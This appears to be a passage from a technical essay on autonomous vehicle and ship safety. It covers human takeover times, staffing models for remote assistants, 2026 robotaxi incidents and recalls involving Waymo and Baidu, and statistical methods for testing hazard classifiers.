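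The driver took over about a second after the warning, much faster than the average in the experiments, but this made little difference. At 116 km/h a car covers 64 metres in two seconds and 129 metres in four. Even if braking starts at once, the car needs about 130 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and about 65 metres in a full emergency stop at 8 m/s². A one-second reaction lengthens the emergency stop to about 97 metres. If the warning came only two seconds before impact, no human response to it could have stopped the car in time.

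This would count as a fast response in a study of takeover times, but the warning came late enough to count as a missed detection. The driver was responsible for watching the road and might have seen the barriers without any warning. Xiaomi's timeline does not show where the driver was looking, or why the software reacted so late to an obstacle that closed the road.

### Whether to count on the human

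Some safety specialists conclude that no safety case should depend on a prompt human response. The Xiaomi driver responded promptly but still had too little time. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking down for most of the six seconds before impact. Better alerts might have helped in Tempe, but they can't eliminate slow responses.

Slow takeovers matter in large fleets. Suppose 10,000 Level 3 cars each drive themselves for an hour a day and meet a hazard that needs a human once every 1,000 hours. The fleet would then need ten takeovers a day. If each driver has 8 seconds and one in ten needs longer, as UDV's results suggest for distracted drivers, one car a day will reach the hazard before its driver has control. Even with a better warning, a driver could still be late every few days.

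Defenders of human fallback reply that the alternative is also unproven. A machine that never depends on a human must always be able to reach a safe state by itself, using the same sensors and software that just failed to handle the situation. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to reach its safe state. At sea there may be no safe state that lasts, so someone has to take over eventually. Defenders can also point to Wróbel and colleagues' survey, in which captains needed about three minutes in their most stressful calls and had eight minutes available.

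That last comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show that every captain would have enough time. The slowest captain reported needing 10 minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time available.

The rules for Level 3 cars already combine the two positions, since the car must act by itself if the driver doesn't respond. This is sound as long as the car begins its manoeuvre while it still has room to finish it. If it waits ten seconds for a response and has too little road left by then, safety still depends on the driver responding.

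The critics are right that in the first seconds the machine has to avoid the collision whether or not anyone answers. Over the following minutes, a human is often best able to resolve the situation, and the developer can rely on one if the safety case states how long the fallback state stays safe. A taxi stopped short of cones on a quiet street might be able to wait ten minutes, which would be too long for a vessel beside a burning quay. The developer then has to show that even a slow responder will arrive within the safe period, and specify what the machine does if nobody comes.

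## Staffing the human side of a fleet

Whether someone answers a stopped taxi in time depends partly on how many other taxis have stopped at the same moment. A company can estimate the staff it needs with one multiplication:

staff kept busy = vehicles × halts per vehicle-hour × hours per halt

If each of 100 vehicles halts once every two hours and each halt takes three minutes of a person's time, the halts occupy an average of 2.5 people (100 vehicles × 0.5 halts per hour × 0.05 hours per halt).

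False halts can take up most of the operators' time. If 100 taxis each meet a real hazard once in 100 hours and raise one false alarm an hour, together they halt 101 times an hour and keep about five people busy, almost entirely with false halts. If each taxi raised a false alarm only once in ten hours, the halts would take about half of one person's time. Staff costs therefore add to companies' incentive to set the threshold too high.

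The formula gives the number of people on duty at any one time, and the operator must employ more than that. Aurora (2026) covers day and night with 12-hour shifts, and each person works three shifts one week and four the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so each desk needs four employees, before allowing for breaks, holidays and sickness.

### Why 2.5 people is not enough

If the work keeps 2.5 people busy on average, three people can do it, but many taxis will have to wait. The table uses Erlang C, a standard formula from telephone engineering that assumes halts occur randomly and independently and handling times vary around the three-minute average.

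| People on duty | Share of time busy | Taxis that have to wait | Average wait, all taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 13% | 9 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 5% | 2 seconds |

Waits grow so sharply because nobody can save up idle time. A quiet ten minutes at two o'clock is no help when four taxis halt together at a quarter past. The less idle time the staff have, the longer a queue lasts once it has formed. For one person working alone, the formula is:

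average wait = handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

With three-minute halts, the wait is 3 minutes when the person is busy 50% of the time, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%.

Larger fleets need proportionally fewer people, but this leaves them less spare capacity when halts increase. With 1,000 taxis and 30 people, the staff are again busy 83% of the time, but the average wait is only 9 seconds because someone is nearly always about to finish. Five people looking after 100 taxis achieve the same wait. Those five could handle almost twice as many halts before the queue grew without limit, while the 30 could handle only 20% more.

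### When the halts have one cause

These calculations hold only if taxis halt independently of one another, but fog, a power cut or a faulty software update can affect a whole fleet within minutes. If halts become ten times as frequent, the 100 taxis need 25 people instead of 2.5 (somewhat fewer, since a stopped taxi can't halt again).

If five people are on duty, they can clear 100 halts an hour, while the taxis produce up to 500. Half the fleet would be stopped within about 12 minutes. The queue would level off at about 80 taxis, because the 20 still driving would then produce only as many halts as the staff could clear. The average stop would last 48 minutes.

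Few companies would pay 20 extra people to wait for the next fog. They can instead reduce the number of halts, take vehicles off the road early, or make sure a long wait does no harm.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The city replied in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The table combines the two accounts.

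| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
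| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. According to KQED, Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases.

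Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion caused by the power cut. Waymo does not say how many of the cars were waiting for an assistant, or for how long. It reported in its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one of these delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA concedes that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, and believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews had to move a car, while the city counts at least four.

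Emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some warning of this problem. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text message from the mayor.

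Most of the waits at dark signals probably don't meet the definition of a false halt. The lights were out and the cars recognised this, so a more accurate classifier would have changed little. Waymo had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, when fewer cars were sending them. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The timing supports this, since the cars had handled dark signals for hours before the requests surged. But the rule that made them wait was also a design choice, and it had become riskier as the fleet grew.

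One stopped car can also cause others to need help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free one particular car first to clear such a jam, and an assistant who handles each request separately will find it hard to see that.

### What Waymo changed

At Waymo, a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. SFCTA reports that the company also introduced a triage system and gave its hotline staff more training.

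Marking the region is probably the most useful of these, because it reduces the work when extra staff would be hardest to find. It also removes some human checks at junctions where traffic is unusually disorderly, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross safely without those checks. The fix is specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood would produce different questions.

The alert could have helped with timing. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension. Ending passenger trips doesn't clear the streets immediately, because each car still has to drive somewhere to park, possibly through more dark junctions. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey in a letter that it can intervene earlier. It monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and can offer fewer taxis, call in more people or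 transfer work to another centre.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, but its representatives could not say how many people it had added to handle surges, according to KQED. They also declined to commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into the cars' software. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds. To meet that limit during a surge, a company needs hotline staff who aren't also answering requests from the cars.

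The state regulator had trouble getting basic figures. At the regulator's conference on 9 January, Waymo claimed that the number of stops was confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the totals while arguing that the event raised no safety issue for the regulator's new rules.

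San Francisco wants those rules to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and public data on the number, length and location of stops. Koopman goes further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. The city's request seems reasonable even if Waymo's account is accurate, because without the length and location of the stops, nobody outside the company and the regulator can work out how many staff would have been enough.

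### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police attributed this to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The first reports came in at 8:57 pm, and the authorities and company staff went out to the cars (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

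One passenger said he had been stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while lorries passed on both sides. His video showed the car's help line repeatedly disconnecting, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports no injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars. China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

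In San Francisco the cause was outside the company, and the cars could move as soon as someone answered. The police description of the Wuhan failure suggests that the fault was in the company's own system. More remote assistants may not help with that kind of failure, particularly if their tools depend on the same system as the cars.

Some stoppages also need people on the street. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday traffic in San Francisco and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A remote assistant cannot move a car with an empty battery. Roadside crews have to be staffed separately from remote assistants, and they work more slowly. If each of the 62 retrievals during the power cut had taken a crew one hour, clearing them within six hours would have needed about ten crews.

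### What companies disclose

In February and March 2026, seven American companies answered Senator Edward J. Markey's questions about their remote staff. The table combines their letters with figures his office collected. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 70 people on duty |
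| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | Can offer fewer taxis when staff are busy |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Software assigns staff to cars from a queue |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Truck pulls over if nobody answers |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Can send field staff if remote help fails |
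| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Car moves to a safe state if the link fails |

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but it has published both numbers. As of February 2026, about 70 people were on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, though not every car was on the road at once. Half of the assistants worked in the Philippines, and a US team handled collisions and other complex events. By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, up from six, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

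On average, a Waymo car receives an answer in "a matter of seconds", and it resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. That average doesn't predict how long cars wait when requests pile up, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. Markey's office focuses on transmission delay and the use of overseas staff. Both could matter if staff steered the cars remotely, but they only answer questions, and an extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes. Waymo's claim that the location of its staff made no difference during the power cut is therefore plausible. A bill that Markey's office has announced would cover location, delay, qualifications and reporting. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for an answer would address the long waits in San Francisco more directly.

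None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles call for help or published a rate of false halts. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but the total number of calls could have risen even as that share fell.

The San Francisco totals give a rough lower limit on how often cars stopped on one exceptional day. If all 829 cars had been in the area for the full 11 hours, 1,593 stops would be one for every 5.7 vehicle-hours. The cars were there for less time, so they stopped more often. This isn't a false-halt rate, because the total includes both needless waits and stops for real obstructions. Waymo told the regulator that nobody can be certain whether a stopped car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. A company that wants to publish a false-halt rate therefore needs experts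 to review at least a random sample of stops.

### Tractors that send pictures

John Deere's autonomous tractors use a simpler division of work. When a tractor detects an obstacle, it stops and sends images to a person, who decides whether it can continue. The reviewer only has to judge what is in the picture, so dismissing a bag blown into the field might take a few seconds.

A stopped tractor can usually wait safely, so the company can keep its staff busy for more of their time and choose a lower threshold for stopping, accepting more false halts. But a tractor that stops for five minutes every hour loses about a twelfth of its working day, which could matter to a farmer trying to finish before rain. John Deere does not appear to have published a false-stop rate for these machines.

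### One control centre, several ships

The IMO's MASS Code allows one remote centre to operate several vessels. The centre should hold a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, stating the crew needed to operate it safely. It also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every national administration that issued one of those documents. The plan can reveal problems that might be missed in the separate documents, such as three of them relying on the same operator.

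A centre must have enough staff for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. If the authorities approved a centre's operators to control one ship, they may need to review the assumptions behind that approval when the centre adds a second. This is a sensible precaution because people in the simulator experiment did worse with three vessels than with one. These provisions set no maximum number of ships per operator.

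Average workload is an especially poor guide to staffing at sea, where a single wait can be dangerous. Suppose one operator looks after ten ferries, each of which needs help for ten minutes once every ten hours. The operator is busy only about a sixth of the time, but roughly one call in seven will come while the operator is helping another ferry. If fog puts all ten ferries into a fallback state at once and each needs five minutes of the operator's time, the last ferry waits 45 minutes, so its fallback state has to stay safe for at least that long.

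## Testing the chain and watching it in service

If a ferry may have to wait 45 minutes for its operator, developers must test whether it can stay safe that long. That test needs a real vessel in a current, so they leave it until late. They usually start with recorded data, then move on to simulation, staged hazards, silent running while a human drives, and a limited service. This order lets them find most faults before anyone is at risk.

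### Five stages and what to measure

| Stage | Hazards missed | False halts | Warning time | Time to human control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Share missed, by type of hazard | False alarms per recorded hour | Distance left at the first signal | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Simulation | Share missed in many versions of a scene | Halts per simulated hour | Seconds left before the car must brake | An assumed figure | Collisions and clearance |
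| Staged hazards | Misses in a few real tests | Halts for harmless look-alikes | As above, with real sensors | Real operators' times | Final position, any contact |
| Silent running | Hazards that only the driver reacted to | Halts the system would have made | Lead over the driver's braking | Not measurable | The human driver's only |
| Limited service | An incomplete count | Halts per hour and per kilometre | From logs | From logs | Crashes, blocked roads, length of stops |

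In a test on recorded driving, the taxi drives on even if the classifier signals at 80 metres, so the test can't show whether the taxi would have stopped in time or whether the car behind would have hit it. In a simulation, the taxi brakes and the traffic responds, but the human's response time is a value the developer chose.

Staged tests put real cones on a closed road or a real flag on a buoy. They should include harmless look-alikes, such as cones on a parked lorry, because otherwise a taxi that stopped for everything would pass. Operators should not know when an alert will come. Under the MASS Code, IMO wants remote operators to take part in "real-case scenarios" before a ship gets its certificates. The test plan should also cover unexpected or mistimed inputs, faults and fallback states.

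In silent running, or shadow mode, a human drives while the classifier, which is not connected to the brakes, records when it would have halted the vehicle. This is an inexpensive way to measure false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it is less useful for measuring misses. For example, a driver who sees traffic cones at 150 metres may change lanes before a classifier that must be within 80 metres to detect them can signal. Engineers then have to replay the approach in simulation to find out whether the classifier would have signalled.

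A limited service restricts a few vehicles or vessels to a few places and hours. At sea, the IMO provides for provisional certificates, which let a ship start operating while full-scale testing continues. National authorities specify the period and area, and the ship's individual systems must have passed their tests first.

Developers should report false halts both per hour and per kilometre. A taxi that averages 20 km/h and makes one false halt every ten hours makes one every 200 kilometres. On a motorway at 100 km/h, the same hourly rate means one false halt every 1,000 kilometres. A company that moved its cars onto motorways could therefore report a lower rate per kilometre without improving the classifier.

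### When the classifier is right and the car drives on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A test of the classifier alone would count this as a correct detection, even though the car didn't stop.

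Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flood risk was high. This narrowed the ODD but left the faulty response to be fixed in a later update.

A numerical example shows how losses build up along the chain. Suppose a classifier signals 95% of hazards, 90% of those signals come early enough, the planner obeys 98% of the timely ones, and the resulting manoeuvre is safe 95% of the time. The share of hazards that end safely is:

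0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.80

A developer could truthfully advertise 95% detection even if the system as a whole fails on one hazard in five. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the overall rate only if engineers measure each step on the cases that got through the step before. A planner that does well with early signals on clear days may do worse with the late signals that fog produces. A test that runs from the hazard to the final outcome avoids this problem.

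### How many hazards a test needs

The harbour monitor flagged all ten of its edited hazards. A monitor with a true detection rate of 69% would have about a 2.5% chance of doing this (0.69¹⁰), which makes 69% the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. The result is therefore compatible with a monitor that misses three hazards in ten.

For larger tests with no misses, there is a simple shortcut. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate:

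m ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This limit puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas the interval for the ten hazards leaves 2.5% on each side. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of hazards, the developer needs about 300 trials, and more if the system misses any:

| Misses during the test | Trials needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|
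| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The developer should set the number of trials in advance, because testing until the figures look good will sometimes pass a bad system by luck. The test hazards must also be separate from those used for conformal calibration, because the threshold was chosen to fit the calibration hazards.

The trials have to be independent too. Suppose a taxi makes ten approaches to each of 30 lane closures and misses none. If every approach to the same closure would give the same result, the 300 approaches count as only 30 trials, and the limit on the miss rate is about 10%.

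Waiting for hazards to occur in traffic can take years. If a taxi meets a hazard once in 100 hours, meeting 300 hazards takes 30,000 hours of driving, which 1,000 taxis working ten hours a day would cover in three days. The same fleet would need more than eight years to meet 300 hazards of a type that occurs once in 100,000 hours.

The shortcut also works for false halts, with hours in place of trials. To show that a taxi makes fewer than one false halt per 1,000 hours, the developer needs about 3,000 hours of normal driving with no false halts.

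### What synthetic hazards can replace

Engineers can build a lane closure in a simulator or edit a fire into a photograph without putting anyone in danger. They can then change one thing at a time, for example by lowering the sun five degrees and leaving the cones in place. If the classifier misses a synthetic hazard, they can look for the cause and stage a real version.

If the classifier catches an edited-in fire, the evidence is weaker than if it misses one. Three hundred fires from one image model may all have the same style of flame, so the 3/n limit would apply only to fires drawn by that model. The classifier may also be reacting to traces of the editing. A developer can check this by using the same method to add harmless objects, such as an extra mooring post, to normal scenes. If the classifier flags those too, its detection of the edited fires is little evidence that it recognizes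 fire.

A small number of real tests can show how far to trust simulated ones. The developer might stage 30 real closures, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare the distances at which the classifier first signals. If it signals at 120 metres in the simulator but at 80 metres on the track, the simulated results are too optimistic. IMO accepts simulation as part of testing some ship systems, but not as a replacement for full-scale tests.

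### Fog, low sun and distance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined how poor conditions affect five object detectors. The detectors had to recognize a stop sign, chosen because a stored map may not show the temporary ones at roadworks and on school buses. Most of the scenes came from a driving simulator, and the team compared the findings qualitatively with recordings from a real test vehicle.

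The team averaged the five detectors' scores. For a safe stop, the average has to be above a threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time / 3.6 + speed² / (250 × friction)

At 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the car needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (friction coefficient 0.25).

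Poor light from fog or a low sun affected the detectors most. The detectors' scores were less consistent for partly hidden objects, and performance dropped when obstructions and bad weather occurred together. All of these effects grew with distance.

Recognising a hazard late is a particular problem on wet roads, where a car needs more distance to stop. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which a taxi recognises a hazard from 80 metres to 40. At 48 km/h, the taxi can still stop in time in fog on a dry road or in clear air on a wet one, but not in fog on a wet road. A developer who tested fog and wet asphalt separately would pass the taxi both times and miss this failure.

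The study is better evidence of which conditions to test than of how often any commercial vehicle fails. All five detectors were trained on the same general collection of photographs, so they may make the same mistakes, and a robotaxi also has other sensors. Stop signs are probably easier to detect than most entries on a trigger list, because they look alike.

### Why misses are harder to count

A false halt stops the car, triggers a takeover request and often annoys the passenger, but a missed detection may leave no trace. If the taxi drives through a closed lane while no workers are there, its log looks like that of an ordinary trip.

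A log of alerts alone leaves out the hazards the classifier missed, so developers should record its score continuously, along with enough sensor data to run a slower or newer model over the trip later. They can also check trips against records the classifier did not have, such as a city's lane-closure permits or a port's notices of diving work.

In Section 9.10 of the MASS Code, IMO asks for logs detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions where they apply. The data should be kept for at least 30 days, protected in an incident and made available to the authorities and accident investigators on request. Thirty days is short for missed detections, since the record may be gone if a diver reports a close pass six weeks later.

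The section has no provision for counting missed detections or false halts. IMO's planned experience-building phase for the code would be a good opportunity to agree on definitions, so that governments can compare ships.

Engineers should also check for a missed hazard when a driver brakes and the classifier has given no signal. An empty taxi has no driver to override it, so reports from police, road crews and the public matter more, but they depend on someone noticing the car and bothering to report it.

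Two incomplete sources can give an estimate of the total, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = misses in source A × misses in source B / misses in both

Suppose a log review finds 20 misses and public reports describe 15, with six in both. The company then knows of 29 misses, but the estimated total is 50. The method assumes that the two sources are independent, but conspicuous misses are more likely to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

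### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's freeway service in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own account of events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the November filings, including recall 26E086.

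| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and, from 25 June, resumes freeway trips |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more closed-lane incidents |
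| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California restricts Waymo's freeway driving |
| 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, for closed lanes and manual traffic control |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and the November recalls 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn.

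The incidents came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May, so Waymo can't treat each car that passes a closure safely as an independent trial.

The three entries on 9 November prove that the update of 6 November did not solve the problem, but we can't tell from them whether it helped. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. At that rate, the chance of three or more independent incidents in the three days after the update would be only about 3%. But all three happened on one day, and if they had a common cause and count as one event, the chance of at least one event in three days is nearly 50%.

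The shortcut for tests without misses also applies here. Given the earlier incident rate and the same amount of freeway driving, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to be equally confident that it had fallen by 90%. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the filings, because the known incidents are a minimum and the filings do not include how many closed lanes the cars avoided.

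### Recognition or response

A better classifier fixes failures to recognise a hazard, but failures to respond properly need changes to the planner or the fallback manoeuvre. The records only partly distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

| Case | What the record describes | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Recognition |
| Flooded road, April | The car detected water but did not stop | Response |
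| Bay Area cones, May | Cars put other hazards first, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both | Unclear |
| School buses, 2025 | Cars stopped or began to stop, then went on too early | Mainly response |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Cars recognised lanes improperly and failed to avoid them | Both, with no breakdown by incident |
| Police hand signals, November | Cars did not stay stopped | Unclear |

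In May, a car might have detected the cones and still steered between them because its planner gave more weight to avoiding something else. The June remedy addressed both detection and planning. According to NHTSA, it improved recognition, gave roadworks higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had already entered one.

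The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted by Wilkins. That suggests Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from closures, which works only for closures it knows about.

The hand-signal cases are unclear because a car that moves off too early may have misread the gesture, lost sight of the officer or given the signal too little weight. A California freeway incident is unclear too. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that police there sometimes slow traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. A Waymo car tried to pass one, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. The Waymo car may have failed to understand the manoeuvre, or it may have detected the patrol car and treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake.

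In the older school-bus case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The defect description also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. This suggests, but does not prove, that a rule against needless obstruction let the cars move too soon.

Waymo finished deploying the school-bus remedy on 17 November 2025, and NHTSA opened a query into it on 6 November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in an online registry, reports that most of the known incidents happened after the deployment was finished. The remedy did not end the problem, although a larger fleet and closer attention could account for some of the later reports.

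### The freeway ban and the crash record

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five areas.

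KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on the closed-lane remedy at the end of November and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. It had updated the software for manual traffic control before filing that recall.

Waymo described the recalls as standard steps and told reporters that "the data confirms that we're making roads safer". The company reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is correct, it doesn't resolve the DMV's concern. The autumn incidents caused no collisions, so a crash count doesn't include them, and an average over all driving is weak evidence about the danger to a road worker behind cones.

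The restriction seems reasonable, since the problem had returned after two software updates and the DMV limited its order to freeways. But some trips will move to local streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, and some passengers will go with human drivers. If Waymo's crash figures hold for those trips, the restriction will move part of the risk elsewhere.

While its cars stay off freeways, Waymo also can't count incidents to show that a new remedy works. It can instead run the new software in the background on cars driven by humans, and stage lane closures on a test track.

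### Retraining after an incident

After incidents like these, engineers usually add the recordings to the training data and retrain the classifier. Retraining changes the scores of harmless scenes as well as hazardous ones, so the old threshold may give a different false-halt rate.

In the taxi example, suppose training on more cones raises the scores of the three closures from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.95, 0.8 and 0.65. The score for the cones on the parked lorry also rises, from 0.6 to 0.75, and the score for the orange awning rises from 0.35 to 0.55. With the threshold at 0.5, the taxi detects all three closures instead of two, but it also raises two false alarms instead of one. Raising the threshold to 0.6 keeps all three detections and removes the false alarm for the awning.

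A change outside the classifier can have a similar effect. Waymo's June remedy slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, a weaker condition than certainty. That should catch more real roadworks but also cause some slowing for cones on the verge. The recall report contains no figures for these effects.

The drawbacks of an update also show up sooner than its benefits. Suppose 1,000 taxis each drive ten hours a day and make one false halt per 100 hours. If an update doubles that rate, the daily total rises from about 100 to about 200, and the company notices on the first day. Suppose the fleet also misses five hazards a day, but the company learns of only one every two days. If the update halves the misses, reports fall from 15 a month to seven or eight, and the company needs about a month of data to distinguish the improvement from chance. Managers who judge the update after a week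 will see only the extra halts and may raise the threshold again.

Once engineers have trained on the recording of an incident, they can't use it as evidence that the new version works, because the classifier may have memorised the scene. If seven cars entered the same closed lane, all seven recordings should go either into the training data or into the test set. The developer should also keep a test set of hazards and hours of normal operation that nobody trains on, and add new recordings regularly, since engineers who tune each version against the same test set gradually fit the system to it.

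For ships, IMO calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which may include updates that affect the compatibility, security or stability of software. A taxi company can release an update to a tenth of its fleet first. In the example, those 100 taxis would make about 20 false halts a day instead of ten, and the company could detect the increase within a few days while the other 900 kept the old version.
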